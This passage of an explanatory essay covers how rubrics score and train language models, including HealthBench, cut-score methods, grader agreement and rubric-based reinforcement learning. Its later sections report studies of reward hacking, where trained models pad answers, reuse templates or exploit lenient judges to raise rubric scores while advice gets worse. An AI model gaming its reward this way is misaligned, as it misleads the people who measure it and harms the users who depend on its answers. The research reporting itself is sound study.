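| Score | | 9 of 22 (41%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |

Neither score would change if another company released a better model, whereas most AILuminate grades would. B scores higher than A even though it leaves out the ambulance. The doctors could correct this only by lowering some of the other weights, because the ambulance already has the maximum of 10 points. An answer that only recommended the drug would score −27 percent, although a model's average cannot go below zero.

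### The same model at 46 and 96 percent

HealthBench also comes in two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, on which physicians strongly agreed. OpenAI has published these scores:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
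| GPT-5 with thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

GPT-5 looks nearly perfect in one column and mediocre in another, just as Glass's second-graders looked much better on "girl" than on "firm".

Comparison with doctors is of limited help in interpreting the scores. In the original study, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13 percent. Those who could work from the answers of April 2025 models scored 48 percent, about the same as the models alone. The gap between unaided physicians and the models is not a reliable measure of medical knowledge, because many of the criteria are about completeness. Busy people write short answers, which lose points for everything they omit.

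By late 2026 the original HealthBench had become less useful for ranking models. The InclusionMed Collaboration (*InclusionMed*, 2026) ran eight models on it while choosing tests for a medical index. The group dropped a benchmark if the top three models all scored at least 85, or if the standard deviation of the eight scores was 4 points or less. HealthBench met the second condition, although the eight included both flagship models and much lighter ones. The rule makes sense for an index meant to tell models apart, as it did for Popham's school tests, but it doesn't show whether the models' medical advice is good enough.

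The index instead uses a successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks were selected from those clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more physicians worked on each rubric. OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), reports 525 tasks and describes a new length deduction of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A 4,000-character answer therefore loses almost 6 points. One setting that made answers about 1,300 characters longer raised the score by 3.9 points before the deduction. If all the extra text came after the first 2,000 characters, the deduction would remove 3.8 of those points.

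Physicians again wrote answers for comparison, this time in their own specialities, with web access and no time limit. Their answers scored 42.7 on clinical consultations, 56.3 on research questions and 32.1 on writing and documentation. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 51.0, 67.0 and 64.1 respectively. The software company Vellum lists later overall scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1.

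An average score hides some large differences. In *InclusionMed*, the ten top-ranked models all did best on patient communication, where their median score was 69.1, compared with 47.0 on medical calculation. Their safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Some of that range may come from missing answers, because a response counted as a failure if the provider's safety filter still blocked it after ten retries.

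### An average is not a pass mark

HealthBench reports how many points a model earns but doesn't set a passing score. This matters because a model can have a high average and still often leave out something required. If an answer has ten independent criteria to meet and meets each with a probability of 90 percent, the average score is 90 percent, but the chance of meeting all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

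In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) report both figures. They gave models 615 questions from business school cases and graded the answers on 8,369 equally weighted criteria drawn from the instructors' solutions.

| Model | Average criteria met | Fully complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
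| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 32.0% |

Claude Fable 5, a much larger model tested later, came out almost level with Sonnet, at 88.0 and 50.9 percent.

Questions have about 13.6 criteria each. If Sonnet missed criteria independently at the same rate, only about 19 percent of its answers would meet every criterion. The actual figure is 49.6 percent, so the misses must be concentrated in particular questions, which helps users who can tell which questions those are. Rubrics also differ in length, and short ones are easier to complete. Patel and colleagues regard full completion as a deliberately harsh measure, since a good analysis needn't contain every point on an instructor's list.

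To decide whether a model is good enough, evaluators have to set a cut score somewhere between earning any points at all and meeting every criterion. Professional examinations often use the Angoff method, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of the estimates is the cut score.

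The idea carries over to rubrics. For the chest pain question, suppose experts think that a barely competent doctor would mention the ambulance with a probability of 0.9, ask about other symptoms with 0.6, explain things plainly with 0.5 and wrongly recommend the drug with 0.1. The expected score is

0.9 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 × 6 = 15.1

That is 69 percent of the 22 points, and both answers in the table fail. An answer that omits the ambulance cannot pass, because the other two criteria add up to only 12 points. These weights happen to ensure this, but on a rubric with thirty small criteria, an answer could omit the ambulance and still pass comfortably. A developer who cares about one criterion above all should therefore make it compulsory.

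Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, set a threshold from doctors' actual answers. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 equally weighted criteria each. For 285 of the cases, physicians wrote answers and a separate group of physicians graded them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the researchers put the threshold at 10. An answer that meets s criteria earns

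max(0, s − 9) / 21

On the new measure, meeting nine criteria earns no credit, meeting ten earns about 5 percent, and meeting thirty earns full credit. Eleven models met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent of the criteria but scored between 17.8 and 32.9 on this measure.

Zheng and colleagues wanted to stop rewarding scattered partial credit, and the formula does that for answers below the threshold. But it can also favour inconsistent models. A model that meets 15 criteria on every case scores 29, while one that alternates between 5 and 25 has the same average accuracy but scores 38, even though half its answers fall below the threshold. Simply counting the answers that reach the threshold would put the steady model ahead. The comparison with doctors is also imprecise, because physicians graded the doctors' answers while GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers. Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 partly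 because it grades strictly.

This kind of threshold is a norm, because if the physicians had met 15 criteria on average, 15 would have become the standard. Of the 135 physicians who wrote or graded answers, 80 were still residents. Angoff's method is less openly norm-referenced, but experts presumably picture a barely competent doctor by thinking of doctors they have known.

### How far the judges agree

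A written criterion sets a fixed standard only if graders apply it consistently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 of the physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time. Two people who said yes that often at random would disagree 35 percent of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but by a smaller margin than the raw agreement rate suggests.

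The LLM judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55 to 75 percent. GPT-4.1, the original grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. This measure gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement. All these figures cover only the 34 consensus criteria. Physicians may agree less on the thousands of other criteria, which they did not select for agreement, though criteria written for a single conversation may also be more concrete and so easier to agree on.

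Physicians' individual harshness or leniency explains little of their disagreement. The physician accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in the decisions, the criterion for 15.8 percent, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-specified conversations might therefore reduce disagreement slightly, since even these flaws explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

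LLM judges differ in leniency, which affects models' scores more than their ranking. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five LLM judges grade answers to 820 problems, most with rubrics. The judges' scores correlated at 0.919 on average, and the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. But their average marks differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, which is enough for a model to meet a fixed pass mark with one judge and miss it with another.

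The researchers correct for this with a model that extends the Rasch formula:

transformed score = a × (ability − difficulty) + leniency

Here, *a* is how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones. The five leniency values must sum to zero, so the correction adjusts every judge to their average. If all five judges are too generous, the corrected scores are too generous as well. A model's ability on this scale, like a rating, is defined relative to a group, in this case 53 model configurations.

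Changing the judge can shift some scores more than others. Inspect Evals reran HealthBench Hard on 250 conversations with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Model | Originally reported | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 20.5 |
| o1 | 8 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 24.3 |

The range shrank from 17 points to about 6. Standard errors were around 2 points, so chance can't explain Claude's rise, though the rerun used only a quarter of the conversations and a newer version of Gemini. The new judge seems to have been stricter on the Consensus version, where o1's error rate rose from 8 to 20 percent.

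Law examiners have the same trouble. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's marks was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The standard formula for averaging k graders, each with reliability r, predicts exactly this:

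k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96

More recently, 15 or 16 German graders marked each of 15 practice exams, using a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average. The range across so many graders exaggerates how much two of them would usually disagree. If the marks were roughly normally distributed, two graders picked at random would have differed by about 2 points on average.

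Rubrics narrow such gaps but don't close them, because people interpret the same criterion differently. Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to align LLM judges with human graders. But comparing answers in pairs was better than rubric scoring at recovering lawyers' ranking of answers written at three levels of quality. Nagl still prefers rubrics for exams, because candidates can see which criterion lost them marks and contest it.

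### Where the rubric is silent

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows how human and AI graders behave when the written standard doesn't settle the score. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam answers, using the same official regulation and reference answers. On ten of the exam answers, the examiners agreed well with one another, and so did three models that the researchers studied closely. Each group had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

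The other five answers were all to one question. Some reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation doesn't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha on this question fell to −0.34. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, three gave scores between the majority's and the strict examiner's, and one came close to the strict examiner's scores but didn't match them consistently.

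This is a small demonstration, with one dissenting examiner and a handful of disputed answers, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues draw a general conclusion from it. Benchmark designers commonly choose an LLM judge for its agreement with a panel of people. Where the panel is divided, this selects judges that agree with the majority, so scores on those questions reflect the panel's majority view even though the rubric doesn't refer to it. The three judges here agreed closely with one another, but that may simply be because they share the majority's interpretation.

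### Norms in the writing of criteria

Norms can affect a rubric score before any judge reads an answer, because they can shape the choice of criteria. HealthBench Consensus uses 34 criteria that were chosen because physicians agreed on them, so a point that only an unusually well-informed doctor would think of is unlikely to be included. The MSCEIT had the same weakness when its key came from the general public. The main HealthBench rubrics leave more room for such points because physicians could write criteria for a single conversation.

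Even when experts agree on the criteria, a typical expert's answer can still score poorly. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, physicians met barely a third of the criteria that other physicians had written. Doctors evidently include much more when they list what an answer should contain than when they write to a patient. A model optimized for such a rubric will cover more of the list, but may answer less like doctors normally do.

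Rubrics can also make answers alike by repeating criteria across cases. ClinConsensus combines criteria written for a single case with shared criteria on topics such as safety and communication. About 42 percent of its 75,000 criteria appear in only one case, while about 40 percent appear in more than 20 cases. Replies that include the usual warnings and follow-up advice will therefore earn points in many cases, whatever the patient asked. This matters more once developers train models on rubrics.

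Models also write criteria. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) has language models draft the tasks, task-specific criteria and reference answers for a language-teaching benchmark, and experts then revise and approve them. The experts can easily remove a bad criterion, but they may be slower to notice a missing one. If the drafted criteria list what a chatbot would say anyway, chatbots will do well on them, though nobody has tested whether this happens here. In a pilot with 39 people, the criteria averaged 3.94 out of 5, but agreement between the raters was poor throughout, so approval may depend a good deal on which expert gives it.

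Rubric scores can still depend on a norm group of models if questions are chosen by how those models performed on them. Zheng and colleagues excluded cases on which answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had met more than half the criteria, so later models' scores of around 50 percent partly reflect that filter. For HealthBench Professional, Soskin Hicks and colleagues raised the share of examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models to about 3.5 times the share in the original pool.

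This can distort comparisons between companies, as OpenMFM points out. Suppose an OpenAI model scores 90 on ordinary tasks and 40 on difficult ones, which make up 10 percent of the pool. Its average is 85. If difficult tasks make up 35 percent of the benchmark, its average drops to 72.5. A rival that scores 85 on both kinds would tie with it on the original pool but lead by 12.5 points on the benchmark, even though the criteria on each task are the same for both models.

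### Good answers that nobody foresaw

A rubric covers the answers its writers expected. Suppose a law exam has ten equally weighted criteria. The fourth requires the candidate to find a contract valid, and the remaining six require applying the rules for valid contracts. A candidate who argues well that the contract is void can meet only the first three criteria and score at most 30 percent, however good the rest of the analysis is.

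German examination law forbids this result. Examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, Nagl explains, or penalise the same error again in the steps that follow from it. A weakly argued alternative can still earn fewer points than a strong one. Nagl suggests writing separate criteria for each defensible path, giving credit for arguments as well as conclusions, and judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. If an answer takes a path that no one anticipated, the judge would have to flag it for a human examiner, which requires recognising a good legal argument that is not on the list. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders on either alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

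Conversely, a rubric can fail to penalize mistakes its writers did not foresee. In the business benchmark, a false claim loses no points if the checklist doesn't cover it. HealthBench has penalties, but a criterion such as "recommends a prescription drug" catches only the error it describes. The length deduction in HealthBench Professional discourages adding claims just to match more criteria, but a short, confident error can still go unpenalized.

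How much a rubric restricts unusual answers depends on the wording of its criteria. An answer can meet the criterion "Tells the person to call an ambulance" in any wording, however odd. "Concludes that the contract is valid" gives credit for only one view of the case, and if that view is simply the one most lawyers hold, the criterion rewards agreement with the majority.

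## Training on rubric scores

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models as well as test them, especially on open-ended tasks with no answer key. But over long training runs, models have learned to raise their scores in ways that make their answers worse.

### From criteria to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

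One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The table contains a paraphrase of the rubric and the weights the researchers gave each category in training.

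| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | important | 0.7 |
| Says what the base deficit indicates | optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of correcting too fast | pitfall | 0.9 |

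The simplest reward is the share of the total weight, here 5.3, that an answer earns, much as on HealthBench. An answer that explains everything but omits the requested dose still earns 4.3 / 5.3, or 81 percent. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. They trained with GRPO in both versions, so an answer's group-relative advantage still depended on the other answers to the same question.

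The single mark worked best overall. Models trained on it scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on marks from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric, and up to 7 percent higher on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA. In another experiment, the researchers trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 of its other conversations.

| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
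|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| The physicians' own rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer alone therefore produced about two thirds of the best rubric's advantage over the plain judge. HealthBench also favours this kind of training because it too scores answers by rubric. The smaller gain on GPQA is better evidence that the model learned something more general.

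Gunjal and colleagues did not compare their method with a reward model trained on preferences. *OpenRubrics* (2026) provides some of that comparison. Its rubric-based reward model outperformed strong models of similar size by 8.4 percent on tests of reward models, and the gains carried over to policies trained with it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) draws the same conclusion, but in its early experiments some models learned to write a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself.

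### Comparing answers to write the criteria

A rubric for training mainly has to distinguish good answers from even better ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β). Suppose we rank the starting model's answers to a prompt from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a reward ranks them on the same scale but makes mistakes. If q(u) is the true rank of the answer that the reward places at u, the trained policy's average quality is

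∫ q(u) exp(u / β) du / ∫ exp(u / β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. When β is 0.1, an answer at the top of the reward's ranking gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one at the bottom. With a perfect ranking, average quality is 0.90. If the reward gets the worse half of the answers in exactly the wrong order, quality stays at 0.90 to two decimal places. If it gets the better half in the wrong order, quality falls to about 0.60.

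Excellent answers are rare in the starting model's own output, so a developer has to take examples from stronger models. A reward model trained on these examples may learn their superficial features. A rubric score depends only on the rubric's criteria, so superficial features that the criteria don't mention don't affect it. For the same reason, two very good answers often get the same score.

Zhang and colleagues break the ties by comparing answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone. A program uses the rubric to score a pool of answers and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then compares these two and revises the criteria to capture what distinguishes them. Repeating this several times adds finer distinctions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

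| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs, from more varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 also judged these contests, so the trained model may have partly learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The score on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, also rose from 30.0 with the first rubric to 35.1 with the last. The effect of variety is less certain than the effect of better answers, because the models that supplied the answers also changed in the last row.

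Comparing answers helps in writing a criterion, even though the finished criterion doesn't refer to other answers. It also limits what the rubric covers. If the main advice doesn't appear until the sixth paragraph in both top answers, comparing them won't produce a criterion against putting it there. *OpenRubrics* derives its criteria by contrasting answers that raters preferred with answers they rejected. If the raters liked familiar phrasing, that preference could enter the rubric as a written standard.

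### Higher scores and worse advice

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric score can rise while answers get worse. The judge may give an answer credit for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

Three frontier models checked the criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, to measure the judge's errors. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models found unmet rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. GPT-4o mini had often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a mention of the right topic instead of the right claim.

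Even with the stronger judge, training made the medical answers worse overall. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4 percent when they compared the answers without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

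Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics covered too little of what an answer should avoid. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It's much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to their model's HealthBench score, perhaps because language models write such criteria badly.

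Including a criterion for conciseness may not be enough, either. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) tracked different kinds of criteria during training and found that the total reward kept rising while the reward for communication style stagnated and the reward for conciseness steadily fell. A policy can lose a few points for length and still increase its total reward if the extra text gains more points on other criteria.

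### Why a sum rewards extra material

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes most of the problem to adding up the points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage was the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness was the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers kept these consensus criteria out of training.

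Training on summed rubric points raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In separate runs that tracked the decline, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

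When the reward is a sum of criterion scores, a criterion adds the same number of points whether it is easy or hard to meet. A correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care may add as much as a reminder to drink water, which the model can already write. The researchers confirmed this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point.

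Their alternative, the protocol-level rubric, groups the criteria into two to five phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a phase's points only if it meets all of that phase's criteria. Each phase also has a failure clause that cancels those points for an error such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a phase has three equally weighted criteria, and a model meets two easy ones with a probability of 0.9 each and a hard one with a probability of 0.3. If the phase's score is the weighted sum of the criteria, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected score. If the phase earns credit only when all three criteria are met, and the model meets them independently, the same improvement adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081, on the hard criterion, which is three times the 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.027, it adds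 on an easy one.

In the runs that tracked the decline, the appropriateness score of the model trained on protocol-level rubrics fell from 50.3 after 50 steps to 35.3 at the end. The table gives the results of the main experiments.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
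| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric, all in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The tighter length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Regrouping the same criteria recovered almost a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing them contributes to it. But in medicine, the single mark that Gunjal and colleagues had used a year earlier did as well as the protocol-level rubric. The rubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the other ways of combining the criteria recovered at most 3.2.

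None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to where it started. After training on the protocol-level rubric, responses ran to 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before. The researchers attribute this to the points a model can still add up across phases. That can't be the whole explanation, because appropriateness was no higher when all the criteria were in one group, which leaves nothing to add up. An answer still has to contain a lot of material to meet every item on a long list. So Mahmoud and colleagues' point about missing penalties probably matters too. However, the single group of criteria also gave a weak training signal, because in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward.

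The untrained model's cautious answers were not ideal, since they left out most of what the case-specific criteria required. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers that came with the same collection of rubrics did better on both measures, with an appropriateness score of 66.3 and a HealthBench score slightly above that of the protocol-level rubric. But it also lowered the score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, by 5.7 points.

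The damage also depends on the task. When rubric points were summed, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who compared stories and other texts without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but suggest that the model may have worked new material into the text instead of appending it.

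Rubric training does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts that each had detailed instructions and about seven criteria from experts. The average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while responses became 33 percent shorter. Such criteria check whether the model did what the user asked, so adding unrequested advice may improve the score less.

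### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler defence, which is to ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of a rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The method scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

Suppose one answer leads its group by four points because of a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of dropping out, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is either four points or zero, while the second's is usually between one and three. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

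The models were trained on medical and science rubrics and tested on prompts in the same two fields from outside the training data. GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the test answers. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
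| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50 percent dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The two models' best scores are close, so dropping criteria mainly slows the later decline. On the science prompts, the model trained on the full rubric lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, and the model trained with half the criteria dropped lost 16.4. A developer with a reliable judge could avoid most of this loss by stopping near the peak. The decline doesn't show in the training reward, which stays above 94 percent of the maximum even late in training, when the stronger judge's scores have fallen.

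Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They compare the probability the policy assigns to its answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the frontier models' scores peaked.

Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite of dropout, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. This is how a designer of norm-referenced tests would choose questions. In medicine, its average late in training was 27.0, lower than with unmodified training, possibly because the model was learning to exploit the criteria that still separated the answers.

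That result comes from a single training run, and psychometrics can be used in other ways. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a criterion's text to predict how difficult it is and how sharply it separates good answers from bad. They then estimate an answer's quality from its whole pattern of passes and failures. A long training run with an independent judge would show whether this method avoids the late decline.

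### Whether the answers stay varied

A rubric gives equal rewards to all answers that meet the same criteria, so the reward itself does not favour the most common of them. But as with an answer key, chance in sampling can still favour one way of meeting the criteria over others, especially without a KL penalty. The main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not use a KL penalty.

The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who measured the policy's entropy, here its uncertainty about the next token. Between steps 300 and 600 on the science prompts, average entropy was 0.295 with the full rubric and 0.347 with dropout. It was 0.356 when they dropped similar criteria together to prevent a near-copy of a missing criterion from rewarding the same exploit. Entropy followed the same order on the medical prompts, with smaller differences. The model trained on the full rubric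 came to rely on templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers late in training reached the length limit.

These figures suggest that a fixed rubric can narrow a model's output and that changing the criteria reduces the effect. But they compare trained models with one another, so they don't show how much variety rubric training removed from the starting model. Low entropy also doesn't necessarily mean few ideas, because a long template contains many predictable tokens regardless of the advice between its headings.

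A before-and-after comparison of variety, like the one on the Olmo 3 models, is missing here. Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to write their rubrics, but their reported results are about the trained model's quality, not the variety of its answers. The results on writing in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are also about quality.

Developers have also used rubrics as anchors for style, to make replies less didactic and more like something a person would write. This is evidence that the tone has become more human, but not that the replies are varied, because a model could give every user the same warm, natural reply.

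Answers that converge on a checklist don't necessarily converge on typical text. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when a rubric stops separating a policy's answers, it is almost always because every answer meets every criterion. Those answers may still differ in anything the checklist doesn't mention, and they can be far from typical. Few people would write 10,900 characters in reply to a five-word message about a baby's fever, and the untrained model's answers were about a quarter as long as those it wrote after training on summed points.

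A reward model trained on preferences can lead a policy into equally strange habits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward model for short stories until almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In clinical counselling, about 60 percent of the trained model's replies began with "Okay", though no written criterion had called for either habit.

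Their remedy combines preferences with written criteria. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 of the policy's answers, looks for patterns the reward model seems to reinforce, and writes a penalty for at most one of them. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. After training, the stories scored 60.5 on an outside benchmark, compared with 54.8 without the penalties.

A judge who sees only one reply has no reason to object if it starts with "Okay". The word becomes a fault when most replies start with it, so someone has to read many replies together before they can write the criterion.

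## Creative writing rewards that pay for rare answers

An infrequency score compares each answer with many others and rises as the answer gets rarer, so it can detect a habit such as opening every reply with "Okay". Psychologists have scored originality this way since the 1960s, and AI developers now use similar scores to make models' stories and ideas more varied. On its own, such a score rewards nonsense, so developers combine it with a measure of quality.

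### Originality as rarity

A typical creativity test asks people to list as many uses for a brick as they can. Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan tested American schoolchildren in the 1960s and gave a point for every answer that no other child in the sample had given. The score therefore depends on how many children take the test. Suppose 1 percent of children would think of grinding the brick into pigment. A child who gives that answer has a 75 percent chance of being the only one to give it in a group of 30 (0.99^29), but a 5 percent chance in a group of 300.

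Children who write long lists also get more chances to score. Even an absurd answer, such as marrying the brick, will probably get a point because no other child will have thought of it.

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile described a method that scores creativity by expert judgment instead of rarity. Several people who know the field, such as poets judging poems, independently rate a set of works for creativity. They get no definition of creativity and compare the works with one another, not with a fixed standard. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites her work in noting that expert readers agree closely when they rank prose and poetry. The scores rank works only within the set, so the same haiku will do better among schoolchildren's haiku than among published poets'. A bizarre poem gains nothing from being unique unless the judges like it, but judges who all prefer familiar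 poems could mark down a good strange one.

### Choosing the rarest good answer

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use rarity to decide which answers a model learns from. Ordinary DPO often pairs the answer that has the highest reward with the one that has the lowest. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair differently:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
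2. The program puts answers near the top of the pool's range of rewards in one group and answers near the bottom in another. A setting called ρ determines how near. At 20 percent, the top group contains every answer in the top fifth of the range.
3. The program takes the rarest answer in the top group as the preferred one and the most common answer in the bottom group as the rejected one.

An answer can count as rare if it has a low probability under the model, uses words that few other answers contain, or is judged rare by an LLM.

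Suppose a model writes 100 metaphors about time, with these results (the numbers are invented).

| Time is ... | Answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a river | 50 | 9 |
| a thief | 25 | 10 |
| a rubber band | 11 | 8 |
| what clocks show | 8 | 2 |
| a sandwich | 5 | 6 |
| the of spoon | 1 | 0 |

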